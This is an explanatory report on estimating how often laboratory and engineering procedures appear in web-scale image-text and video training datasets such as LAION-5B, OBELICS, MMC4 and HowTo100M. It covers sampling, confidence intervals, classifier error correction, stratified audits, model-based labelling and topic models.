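# Laboratory and technical procedures in web-scale image-text and video training data

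## The datasets and what counts as technical procedure

AI models that handle pictures and video learn from collections of captioned images, illustrated web pages or online videos from the public web. The largest collections contain billions of images or millions of hours of footage. Some of this material consists of technical procedures. A technical procedure is a step-by-step account, in words or pictures, of how to carry out a laboratory, chemical or engineering task, such as measuring the acid in vinegar or replacing the bearing in a pump.

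Little is known about the prevalence of such material, meaning the share of items in a collection that contain it. No published study appears to have measured it directly in any of the main collections by having people judge a sample of items against a definition. Most available figures are proxies, such as topic shares or website categories, that researchers measured for other purposes.

### Why the question arises

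Work on text models gives a practical reason for asking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dual-use biology (knowledge that serves ordinary research but could also serve weapons work) from language models' training data, which made it much harder to train that knowledge back in later. They studied only text models and left multimodal models, which also take in images or video, to future work. A developer who wanted to do the same for a multimodal model would need more than a text filter, which would miss a scanned page stored as an image or a demonstration whose details are visible on the bench but not mentioned in the narration.

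The safety screens on image and video collections mostly look for sexual or offensive content, not technical procedure. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, tagged pornographic and otherwise offensive images. *MONET* (2026), a newer dataset that draws partly on the same English-language pairs, describes three classifiers for sexual or similarly unsuitable images. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026), in *LAION-BVD*, added no safety filter when they gathered their videos, reasoning that the hosting platforms already moderate content. None of these measures would exclude a chemistry lesson. The older collections also remain in use. *Xuanwu* (2026), a multimodal model for content platforms, lists LAION-5B among its data sources.

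The share of technical procedure in a collection is almost certainly far larger than the share of hazardous material, because nearly all laboratory and engineering content is ordinary education or trade knowledge. Even a word list built around biological threats flags much harmless science. The blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used flagged 9.36% of documents in the data for the final phase of training, and a second classifier then cleared nearly half of those. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by international experts, supports filtering as a safeguard but adds that whether data is harmful depends on context.

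### Common Crawl

Most open collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. It copies part of the public web about once a month and gives the archive away. The November 2026 crawl holds 2.2 billion pages.

Those pages mostly come without their images. According to an answer on the project's mailing list, signed Sebastian, the crawler normally skips images, sound and video, though a few million such files have slipped in. For YouTube videos, the archive keeps only the surrounding HTML page, with its metadata and a little text, as the engineer Sebastian Nagel notes in Behrendt's forum thread *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (2022).

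The archive supplies the addresses of images and videos. According to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024), each crawl comes in three versions: WARC files with the raw pages, WET files with plain text only, and WAT files with metadata and links. Dataset builders extract image or video links from these files and download the media themselves, often years after the crawl, when many links no longer work. *OBELICS* (2023), which describes a collection of illustrated web pages, reports that 55% of the image downloads succeeded, and Hochlehnert and colleagues got about 60% of the videos they tried.

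### Image-caption pairs and the CLIP filter

An image-caption pair is one image with one short text. The text is usually alt-text, a description that web authors attach to an image for screen readers and for when the image fails to load. Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B by collecting every image link with alt-text from Common Crawl's WAT files, downloading the images, and dropping texts under five characters and files under five kilobytes. Each entry in the published dataset consists of a link, the text, the image's dimensions and a few automatic scores, but not the image itself.

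Suppose a teacher publishes a web page on vinegar titration, a standard school exercise in which pupils find out how much acid is in vinegar by adding an alkali of known strength until an indicator changes colour. The page has a written method and a photograph of the glassware with the alt-text "vinegar titration". This form of data includes the photograph and its alt-text but not the written method.

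Alt-text is also unreliable. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt-text, and that 10.9% of the images with alt-text had only filler such as "blank". Many site owners write alt-text to improve their search rankings. Dataset builders therefore need to automatically discard pairs whose text has little to do with the image, and they usually use CLIP to do this.

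CLIP is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector *u*; the other turns a text into a vector *v* of the same length. Training pushes the vectors of true pairs towards the same direction and the vectors of mismatched pairs apart. The match between any image and any text is then the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

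cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

A CLIP filter scores how well each image matches its text and deletes pairs that score below a cut-off. LAION-5B used a cut-off of 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for everything else, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates. DataComp, a similar collection, kept the best-scoring 30%.

The score measures whether the words and picture match, but doesn't directly measure whether either is instructive. A clear photo of a burette (the graduated glass tube that delivers the alkali) with the alt-text "burette" should score well, while a scanned method sheet labelled "worksheet 3, page 2" could easily fall below the cutoff. Nobody seems to have tested this for technical material. Hong and colleagues did show that the filter changes what a collection contains. In their audit of DataComp's raw pool, images from stock-photo sites and from American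 and British news sites passed the filter at much higher rates than average. The share of technical material measured after CLIP filtering may therefore differ a good deal from its share on the web.

### Interleaved documents

An interleaved document keeps the running text of a page and places the images between the passages. The titration page would keep its method in this format, so whole procedures are much more likely to appear in interleaved documents than in image-caption pairs.

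There are two ways to build an interleaved image-text dataset. The OBELICS team worked from the HTML source of pages crawled between 2020 and early 2023, removed menus, advertisements and logos, and kept the remaining text and pictures in their original order. Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal C4* (MMC4), started with C4, a text-only collection taken from a single crawl in April 2019. They retrieved the pages' images in 2022 and used a program to place them by CLIP score rather than by their position on the page. The program scores every image against every sentence, discards images that score below 0.15 against all of them, and distributes the rest so that each sentence normally receives at most one image.

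Zhu and colleagues checked 836 images by hand and judged 80.4% of them well aligned with their sentences. That rate is good for general training but leaves some doubt for procedures. The text stays in order, but a picture of the final burette reading might end up beside the sentence about the first one.

### Narrated video

In narrated video, the language comes from the speech, stored as subtitles or as an automatic transcript. Miech, Zhukov and colleagues (2019) built the best-known example, *HowTo100M*, by taking practical tasks from the advice site WikiHow, searching YouTube for "how to" plus each task's name, and keeping videos with English subtitles. They then cut every video at its subtitle lines, so that each line became the caption of the few seconds in which it was spoken.

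The speech only loosely matches the video, because people talk about things before or after they do them, and ask viewers to subscribe. Miech and colleagues inspected 400 clips and found that only 51% showed at least one object or action mentioned in the caption. The transcripts also don't mark where one step ends and the next begins, as *Leveraging Procedural Knowledge and Task Hierarchies for Efficient Instructional Video Pre-training* (2025) points out.

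For LAION-BVD, Hochlehnert and colleagues extracted video links from Common Crawl's WAT files, regardless of subject, and downloaded 80 million videos, nearly all from YouTube. For the captioned part, they cut videos at scene changes and had one model describe each clip in at most 20 words and another describe its sound in at most 10. A titration lesson might have the caption "a person in a lab coat adds liquid to a flask". The teacher's explanation is still in the audio track, but a search of the captions wouldn't find it.

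### Four levels of content

"Contains laboratory material" can mean very different things, and it helps to separate four levels:

- **Mention:** the subject comes up.
- **Display:** equipment or materials are visible.
- **Partial steps:** the item explains some of what to do.
- **Complete procedure:** a reader or viewer could carry out the task from this item alone.

The last two are the hardest to tell apart. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) offers a usable test. It treats a procedure as a sequence of actions towards a goal, and records each procedure's goal, required resources and ordered steps. A set of steps fails if it has a "critical failure", meaning an omission, contradiction or vagueness serious enough to prevent the goal or make the instructions unusable. One example is a text that reads like a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker but omits the cooking times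 and heat settings, so a cook could not rely on it. Chang and colleagues designed the test to grade instructions written by language models against a reference version. Applying it to web pages or videos requires a judge who already knows the task.

For the titration, leaving out the concentration of the alkali would be a critical failure, because the pupil could finish the experiment but not calculate the result. The table gives an invented example of each level for each form of data.

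| Level | Image-caption pair | Interleaved document | Narrated video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | Photo of a classroom, captioned "students learn titration" | School newsletter that lists titration among the term's topics | Pupil's vlog that brings up a titration test |
| Display | Photo of a burette above a flask, captioned "titration apparatus" | Supplier's page with pictures of burettes and indicator bottles | Shot of a filled burette while the presenter discusses exam grades |
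| Partial steps | Diagram with the label "add alkali until the indicator turns pink" | Revision page that explains the colour change and gives no quantities | Short video in which a teacher fills and reads the burette |
| Complete procedure | Legible scan of the whole method sheet | The method as text, with a photo at each stage | Full lesson, from measuring out the vinegar to the final calculation |

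An image-caption pair can reach the top level only if the image itself contains the written instructions. This is probably uncommon. In a manual check of 250 OBELICS documents, which have a similar web origin, 5% contained images of structured text, such as slides, tables and scans. The levels do not nest perfectly, because a page of instructions with no pictures of the glassware is a complete procedure but does not meet the display level.

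Topic shares and site categories mostly show whether a subject is mentioned, so they can include many items in which nobody explains any steps.

### Units of counting

A share also depends on the unit counted. In an invented collection of 100 videos, four are laboratory demonstrations of 15 minutes each, and the other 96 are general videos of 5 minutes each. In the demonstrations, a teacher talks steadily in front of a fixed camera, so they have 10 subtitle lines, 1 scene and 150 tokens per minute (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which models process text). The general videos have less talk and more cuts, with 4 subtitle lines, 5 scenes and 50 tokens per minute.

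| Unit | Demonstrations | Whole collection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Minutes | 60 | 540 | 11% |
| Clips cut at subtitle lines | 600 | 2,520 | 24% |
| Clips cut at scene changes | 60 | 2,460 | 2% |
| Transcript tokens | 9,000 | 33,000 | 27% |

Every figure is correct, and the largest is more than ten times the smallest. HowTo100M uses the subtitle method to cut clips, and LAION-BVD uses the scene method.

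The median video in LAION-BVD lasts 3.5 minutes, but the mean is 10.1 because a minority of long videos raises the average. Almost 7.5% run for half an hour or more, so they account for over a fifth of the total hours. If lectures and workshop demonstrations tend to be long, they will make up a larger share of the hours than of the videos. However, the captioned part of LAION-BVD excludes videos over 30 minutes and clips with almost no motion, so some of these lectures are missing from it.

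Illustrated web pages raise the same difficulty. The median MMC4 document has 2 images, while the mean is close to 6. A share calculated by image therefore mostly reflects the pages with many pictures, while a share calculated by document gives a page with one picture the same weight as a page with twenty.

The choice of unit can determine the count in advance. HowTo100M's clips last about four seconds on average, and a four-second clip is too short to show a complete titration. Counting by clip would yield zero complete procedures of that length, even if every video in the collection taught one from beginning to end.

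## Estimating rare content from a sample

OBELICS holds 141 million documents. Reading them at one a minute, day and night, would take about 268 years, so a direct audit of a large collection has to use a sample. The auditor draws items at random, judges each against a definition, and uses the share that meet it as an estimate for the whole collection. Opinion polls work the same way, but they usually measure views that a large part of the public holds. Complete technical procedures are probably much rarer, so a sample large enough for a poll may contain none.

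### What a random sample can show

In a simple random sample, every item in the collection has the same chance of selection. Suppose an auditor reads 1,000 documents drawn this way and finds that 3 contain a complete procedure. The estimated share is 0.3%, but another draw might easily have produced 1 or 6, so the estimate needs a range. The usual choice is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that produces a range containing the true share in about 95% of repeated samples.

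The simplest version, the Wald interval, takes the sample share *p̂* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of items read. For 3 finds in 1,000 it runs from −0.04% to 0.64%, and no share can be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which true shares could plausibly have produced the sample:

( *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ) / ( 1 + *z*²/*n* ), with *z* = 1.96

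This gives a range of 0.10% to 0.88%, or about 140,000 to 1.2 million documents in a collection the size of OBELICS. The choice of formula matters most in small samples. For samples of 20, *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports that nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true share only 85.1% of the time on average, compared with 95.3% for Wilson intervals.

A sample with no finds still sets an upper limit. If the true share is *p*, the chance that *n* random items include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Suppose someone reread the 250 documents that the OBELICS team checked by hand and found no complete procedure. The true share could still be as high as 1.2%, or about 1.7 million documents. Similarly, if none of the 400 HowTo100M clips that Miech and colleagues inspected showed laboratory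 glassware, up to 0.75% of all the clips still might. (The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit for 250 documents, 1.5%, because it divides the 5% risk of error between the two ends of the range.)

### How many items a rare property needs

An auditor can turn the Wald formula round to find out how many items to label. For rare content the margin of error should be relative to the share itself, as McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, argue. A margin of 0.1 percentage points is very good for a share of 10% and useless for a share of 0.05%. If the margin may be at most a fraction *ε* of the share *p*, then

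*z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* ) = *εp*, and so *n* = *z*²(1 − *p*) / (*ε*²*p*)

An auditor needs about 27,300 labelled items to estimate a prevalence of 0.35% to within a fifth of its value (*p* = 0.0035, *ε* = 0.2). At a minute each, labelling them would take one person more than eleven working weeks.

Those 27,300 items would include about 96 finds, and the number of finds is what really sets the precision. A margin of one fifth takes roughly 96 finds however rare the content is, so the sample has to grow as the share shrinks. McGrath and Burke recommend relative margins between a tenth and a half, and the formula gives these sample sizes, rounded to two digits:

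| True share | Within a half | Within a fifth | Within a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 38,000 |
| 0.35% | 4,400 | 27,000 | 110,000 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 380,000 |
| 0.01% | 150,000 | 960,000 | 3.8 million |

The formula requires a guess at the share the auditor wants to measure. If the true share were 0.1% instead of 0.35%, the 27,300 labels would yield only about 27 finds, and the margin would widen to more than a third. A small pilot sample, or a proxy such as a topic share, can at least supply the order of magnitude.

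The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Clips from one video resemble each other, as do pages from one website, so 27,300 clips cut from 500 videos would provide much less information than 27,300 clips each cut from a different video. If the auditor can only download items whose links still work, the estimate applies only to those items, which may differ from the rest.

### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

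Even when a program can score every document in a collection, some labelling is still needed, because the raw count of what a classifier flags can be far off. For example, nearly half of the flags from the biology blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used were unnecessary.

Two error rates determine how far off the count is. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other items that it leaves alone. The flagged share is made up of true cases caught and other items wrongly caught:

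flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* does step by step, gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 might flag 1.3% of a collection. The corrected share of true cases is then 0.003/0.89, or about 0.34%. Every 100,000 documents would contain about 337 true cases, of which the classifier flags 303. It also flags 997 of the other 99,663 documents, so fewer than a quarter of its flags are correct, even though both error rates seem low.

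If the specificity is really 0.985, half a percentage point lower, the classifier would flag 1.5% of a collection that contained no technical procedures. The formula then gives −0.23%, which is impossible as a share, and the true share can no longer be distinguished from zero.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate how often users see content that breaks the site's rules. When the true share is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the flags wrong. Missed cases distort the estimate less, because a classifier that misses a tenth of them lowers the count by a tenth at most.

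The specificity is also estimated from a sample, so the final interval should include its uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that does this, whereas several of the intervals in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* treat both error rates as known. The difference is large for rare content. If the auditor measured the specificity of 0.99 on 1,000 documents that contain no procedures, the margin on the corrected share would be about 0.7 percentage points, twice the estimate. Reducing the margin to a fifth of the estimate would take around 105,000 such documents, nearly four times the labour of the plain random sample that the classifier was meant to replace.

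There is also some disagreement about whether an auditor can measure a classifier's error rates once and reuse them on other data. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of items changes, provided the classifier's errors depend only on whether an item is a true case. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that real classifiers can violate this condition badly. Fiedler used language models to grade other models' exam answers and summarised each grader's quality as sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula. This score is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses at random. One grader scored 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on another's.

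The condition looks doubtful for technical procedures too. A classifier is much more likely to mistake a recipe than a football report for a laboratory method, so its specificity will probably be lower in a collection full of recipes. Specificity should therefore be measured separately for each collection, because an auditor who applied a figure from news pages to a collection full of recipes would overestimate its share of laboratory content.

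No correction helps when a classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper on automated graders with low sensitivity, points out that a flagged share of zero puts no limit on the true share unless people independently label some items. A word filter run on LAION-BVD's captions of 20 words or fewer might well flag nothing.

### Two-stage samples

The classifier is more useful for deciding where people should look. In a stratified sample, the auditor divides the collection into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each result by the size of its group. In a two-stage audit, the auditor first groups all the items by an easily computed score, then labels many of the high-scoring items and a random sample of the rest to catch what the score missed.

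Suppose the classifier from the last example runs over an invented collection of 100 million documents and flags 1.3 million. People label 2,000 of the flagged documents and 12,000 of the others:

| Group | Documents | Labelled | Finds | Estimated true cases | 95% range (Wilson) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.3 million | 2,000 | 460 (23%) | 299,000 | 276,000 to 324,000 |
| Not flagged | 98.7 million | 12,000 | 4 (0.033%) | 33,000 | 13,000 to 85,000 |

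The total is about 332,000 documents, or 0.33%. To get its upper limit, the auditor takes the distance from each estimate to its upper limit, squares the two distances, adds them, takes the square root and adds the result to the total. The lower limit is calculated the same way, with the distances to the lower limits and a subtraction at the end. The range is about 0.30% to 0.39% from 14,000 labels, and a simple random sample would need around 65,000 for a range that narrow. The calculation doesn't use the classifier's specificity, because people have checked both groups.

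Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, where reviewers found only four true cases in 12,000 documents. Without sampling this group, the audit would miss about a tenth of the true cases, and nobody would know whether it had missed a tenth or half. A classifier that reads only text, for example, would leave all scanned method sheets in the unflagged group.

The overall margin is smallest when an auditor divides the labels among the groups in proportion to each group's size multiplied by its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no property is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). In this example, about 3,300 of the 14,000 labels, almost a quarter, would go to the flagged group, which makes up 1.3% of the collection.

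A poor classifier widens the range but does not bias the estimate, because the estimate is calculated from the labels and the known group sizes. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, recommend this kind of sampling for estimating how much rule-breaking content a platform catches, and tried it on part of Reddit. The method is also practical for small projects. *Bayesian Stratified Sampling to Assess Corpus Utility* used it to estimate how many of 45,820 files in a text collection were real documents rather than empty or broken ones. The researchers sorted the files with simple pattern detectors, read ten from each group as a pilot, and settled on a sample of 200.

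*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) estimates how many Texas police crash reports mention a pregnant person among those involved, using a two-stage count on the scale that a training collection would require. A word-pattern search of 5,018,079 reports flagged 6,840. A language-processing model read all of these and confirmed 5,333, then read a random 499,306 of the remaining reports to estimate how many the search had missed. Checked against people who judged a sample of reports without seeing its answers, the model had a sensitivity of 0.999 and a specificity that rounded to 1.000. The corrected total was 5,467 crashes (range 5,306 to 5,577), about 0.11% of the reports.

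Rafe and Das were right to use these error rates to correct only the flagged group. Among five million unflagged reports, even a specificity of 0.9999 would produce about 500 false positives. Checking whether a report mentions a pregnancy is also easier than auditing technical procedures, where two careful readers can disagree about whether a web page leaves out a critical step.

An auditor can let a document's chance of selection rise smoothly with its score instead of dividing the collection into groups. The auditor then weights each positive by one divided by its chance of selection, so a positive with a 1-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000. Dobi and colleagues sample this way every day and get 6 to 11 times as many positives from the same number of labels as they would without the score. *DISCount* (2023) applies the idea to large image collections, using an object detector to guide which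 images people check.

An auditor can favor high-scoring items too heavily. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score gave an interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because a few low-scoring items with enormous weights dominated every estimate. More elaborate schemes adjust the sampling as labels come in. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends comparing any such scheme with a plain stratified sample that uses the same scores, and counting the labels used in the pilot. For a one-off audit, a stratified sample with a few groups is probably enough.

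### When labellers disagree

These estimates assume that the labels are right. Audits usually have two or more people label some of the same items, but the percentage on which they agree is almost meaningless for rare content. Suppose two people read the same 1,000 documents and each flag 10 as complete procedures, but only 5 documents are flagged by both. They agree on 990 documents, or 99%, but the estimated share of complete procedures is 0.5% if both people must flag a document and 1.5% if one flag is enough.

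Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two people who each flag 1% of documents at random would agree 98.02% of the time, so κ in this example is only 0.49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can be used when the number of labellers varies from item to item. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), reviewers of AI-generated answers about images agreed 98.3% of the time, with an alpha of 0.86.

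*Seeing is not Enough* (2026), in which people labelled the visible stage of a process in a photograph, is probably the closest published case to labelling laboratory steps. On 120 images with two labels each, they agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.72. The kappa was calculated with chance agreement of 50%, because each image came from near the boundary between two stages. An audit where nearly every item is a "no" should not be expected to produce the same kappa.

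In tests by Dobi and colleagues, the majority vote of three trained reviewers found about 3 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer, and raised fewer false alarms. Having three people review all 14,000 documents would triple the cost, so an auditor might use three reviewers only for documents that at least one person flags, plus a random sample of the rest.

### Vision-language models as labellers

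A vision-language model, which takes images and text together, can label a large sample for a small fraction of what people cost. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared six models with professional reviewers at classifying 1,500 social media videos by topics such as drugs or armed conflict. The reviewers cost $974 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $56. Gemini found 98% of the positive videos, about as many as the reviewers did, but only 84% of its flags were correct, compared with 98% of theirs. It wrongly flagged, for example, a video about a lawn care company titled "grass dealer".

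More than half of the videos in that test were positive, and the published figures imply that Gemini wrongly flagged about 23% of the negative ones. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for applying such rates at a different prevalence. The share of flags that are correct is the number of true cases flagged divided by the total number flagged. At a prevalence of 0.35%, only about 1.5% of Gemini's flags would be correct. The real figure would probably be higher, because random videos are easier to rule out than videos on neighbouring topics, but a high score on a balanced test is not evidence that a model can count rare content accurately.

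Dobi and colleagues compared newer models with a single trained reviewer, using experts' decisions as the standard. On one of Pinterest's policies, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer did, while GPT-5.4 caught 8 points fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. But Gemini's false-alarm rate was 3.3 points above the reviewer's, while the other two models' rates were 2.7 points below. If only 0.35% of items have a property, an extra 3.3 points of false alarms would far outnumber the true cases, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are better for estimating its share even though they miss more violations. A majority vote of three model calls closed most of the gap with the human reviewer.

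Models can also apply a definition more strictly or loosely than people do. For *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people reviewed 127 test questions that a model seemed to have got wrong, and marked those where a bad or ambiguous question was to blame. By majority vote, they marked 15.7%. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 10.5% and GPT-5.4 marked 2.6%, a sixth of the human figure, although each model agreed with the human majority on more than 84% of the questions.

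Other comparisons between models and people look better. In *VRIQ* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 92.8% of 1,045 judgements about whether a description matched an image, with a kappa of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with GPT-5.2 more often than people did, on 97.4% of labels, so agreement between two models may partly reflect shared mistakes. *DifFRACT* (2026) found that in four of five experiments, a model agreed with individual annotators about as often as they agreed with each other. But one effect shrank from 7.9 points to 2.5 under the model's labels and was no longer statistically significant.

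In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tested models on interpreting images from professional life-science work, such as gels and cell counts, and the best two got 26.5% right. Most errors came from misreading the image. Recognising a gel is much easier than reading one, so a model may well be adequate for the display level but unreliable at deciding whether a filmed procedure is complete.

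Dobi and colleagues deal with these errors by having people check a random subset of the items the model has labelled, drawn by the same sampling rules as the main sample. The measured error rates then apply to the mix of items the audit covers.

A model may also refuse to answer. Lau and colleagues could not test Claude Fable 5 because its safety systems blocked most of their requests. In an audit of technical content, refusals would cluster on biology and chemistry, so counting them as "no" would lower the estimated share of that content. If a model identified 35 of 10,000 documents as technical and refused to answer for 20 others, the sample share could be anywhere from 0.35% to 0.55% until a person read those 20.

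## MMC4 and OBELICS: topic models of illustrated web pages

MMC4 and OBELICS are the two best-documented open collections of interleaved documents. MMC4 has 101.2 million documents with 571 million images, and OBELICS has 141 million documents with 353 million images. Both teams published topic models, which estimate how much of the text belongs to subjects such as travel, politics or research. Without a direct audit, these estimates are the closest available figures, but they are only proxies because they measure vocabulary, and a page can use chemistry terms without explaining a laboratory procedure.

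### How the topic model works

Both teams used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan brought to machine learning in 2003. The input is the text of a set of documents, without the images, and a number of topics chosen in advance by the researcher. Researchers usually remove very common words such as "the" first. The program then counts how often each word occurs in each document, ignoring word order.

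LDA treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with probabilities. A chemistry topic would give high probabilities to "acid" and "solution" and a very low one to "goalkeeper". The program infers these lists from which words tend to occur in the same documents, without anyone writing them by hand.

One common way to do this, Gibbs sampling, begins by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. The program then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them, choosing topic *k* with a probability proportional to

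(*n*ₔₖ + α) × (*n*ₖᵥ + β) / (*n*ₖ + *V*β)

Here *n*ₔₖ is the number of other words in the document that currently belong to topic *k*, *n*ₖᵥ is the number of times this word belongs to topic *k* in the whole sample, *n*ₖ is the total number of words in the topic, and *V* is the vocabulary size. The small constants α and β keep any probability from being zero.

On the vinegar titration page, the word "solution" might appear alongside 40 words that currently belong to a chemistry topic and 10 that belong to a business topic. It might make up 0.5% of the chemistry topic and 1% of the business topic. Leaving out the constants, the weights are 40 × 0.005 = 0.2 for chemistry and 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 for business, so the word goes to chemistry with a probability of two thirds. After many passes, words that often appear together end up in the same topic.

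The output has two parts. One is the word list for each topic, of which researchers usually print the top ten or twenty. The other is the mixture for each document. If 120 of the titration page's 200 counted words end up in a chemistry topic, 60 in an education topic and 20 in a food topic, its mixture is roughly 60%, 30% and 10%. A topic's share of the collection is the average of these percentages over all *M* documents:

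share of topic *k* = (θ₁ₖ + θ₂ₖ + … + θₘₖ) / *M*

A share of 1% could therefore mean that one document in a hundred is entirely about chemistry, or that a tenth of the words in one document in ten are about it. Because the share is an average across documents, a share of 1% also means that at most 2% of documents can have half or more of their words on the topic. The shares of all the topics add up to 100% because the program assigns every word to a topic.

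LDA ignores word order, so shuffling the steps of a method into nonsense would not change its topic mixture. A topic's share therefore shows little about the four levels of content beyond mention.

Someone has to label each topic after reading its top words, because the program doesn't generate labels. Readers of the finished table tend to notice the labels first.

### The 30 topics of MMC4

Zhu and colleagues ran LDA with 30 topics on a random sample of 22,000 MMC4 documents and had GPT-4 name each topic from its top 20 words. Two names suggest technical content. Research has a 1.43% share, the smallest of the 30, and Engineering has 2.81%.

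The ten words listed for the Research topic are "data, download, research, analysis, study, al, cells, memory, studies, results". The "al" presumably comes from "et al." in citations. "Cells" could come from biology, batteries or spreadsheets, and "memory" from psychology or computing. None of the ten names a piece of equipment, a material or a laboratory action. The words for Engineering are "water, energy, system, power, air, temperature, heat, systems, gas, solar", which could come from a heat exchanger manual, a boiler advertisement or a news report on solar farms.

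The upper limit above implies that at most 2.9% of MMC4's documents, or about 2.9 million, can be half or more Research. This limits only the number of documents with this vocabulary, and procedures can also appear in other topics. Automotive (3.20%), for example, may include repair guides. Food has the words that read most like instructions, with "add", "recipe" and "minutes" near the top of its list.

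MMC4 could contain chemistry even though the topic model has no chemistry topic. Each of the 30 topics covers, on average, as much text as about 730 of the 22,000 sampled documents. If 0.1% of documents contained a laboratory procedure, the sample would include only about 22 of them, and the model would probably assign their words to Research, Engineering or Education.

### OBELICS at 20 and at 200 topics

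*OBELICS* presents two topic models, one with 20 topics and one with 200, each trained on 100,000 random documents. The smaller model has no topic for chemistry, engineering or research. Its nearest equivalent is Climate, at 3.46%. Six of the ten words printed for MMC4's Engineering topic, which is at 2.81%, are also top words of Climate in OBELICS ("water", "energy", "system", "power", "gas" and "solar"). Comparing the two tables by topic name alone would miss this overlap.

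At 200 topics, something close to chemistry appears. Physical/Quantum Sciences has a share of 0.35%, and its top words include "chemical", "process", "material", "liquid" and "salt", alongside "quantum", "radiation" and "pollution". Several other topics could also hold laboratory or engineering content, and the total depends on how many of them one adds:

| Topic added | Share | Running total | Some of its top words |
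|---|---|---|---|
| Physical/Quantum Sciences | 0.35% | 0.35% | chemical, process, material, quantum |
| Industrial Production | 0.28% | 0.63% | manufacturing, steel, mine, port |
| Medical Research | 0.41% | 1.04% | cells, gene, protein, clinical |
| Electronic Devices | 0.41% | 1.45% | battery, signal, switch, sensor |
| Technological Systems | 0.68% | 2.13% | system, process, performance, quality |
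| Scientific Research | 0.41% | 2.54% | study, data, risk, findings |
| Academic Research | 0.66% | 3.20% | university, professor, institute, degree |

The total rises ninefold across the rows, from the equivalent of about 490,000 documents to 4.5 million, even though every row covers the same documents. 2.13% is probably the most reasonable proxy for laboratory and engineering subjects combined. The words in the Academic Research topic mostly describe universities as institutions, and those in Scientific Research resemble reports of published findings. But even the 2.13% includes a lot of business news, judging by "company", "gold" and "port" in Industrial Production.

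Adding up technical topics by name can also leave out relevant ones. The topic Dimensions and Positioning (0.47%) has top words such as "side", "cut", "line", "hand" and "size", which could easily come from instructions for sewing or woodwork, but someone going by the topic's name would not include it.

Some of the other names are plainly unreliable. Tobacco and Cookies combines smoking with website notices about tracking cookies, and another topic is called Israel and Fishing. The top words of Transportation begin "document, token, road, end, replaced". All of these except "road" come from a placeholder that the OBELICS team inserted wherever a page seemed to change subject, and that ended up in the topic model. Music Industry, Competitive Sports and Personal Experiences are each used as the name of two different topics.

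The two papers may also calculate their rates differently. Zhu and colleagues state that theirs are averages over documents, but the OBELICS column is headed "Ratio", with no explanation of whether it is an average over documents or a share of all words. If technical pages are longer than other pages, the share of all words would be higher than the average over documents.

According to *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), a model with too few topics produces very general ones that are hard to interpret, which is consistent with chemistry disappearing at 20 topics. *How Many Topics?* (2014) proposes choosing the number by running the model repeatedly on different samples of the documents and from different random starting points, and checking whether the top words stay the same.

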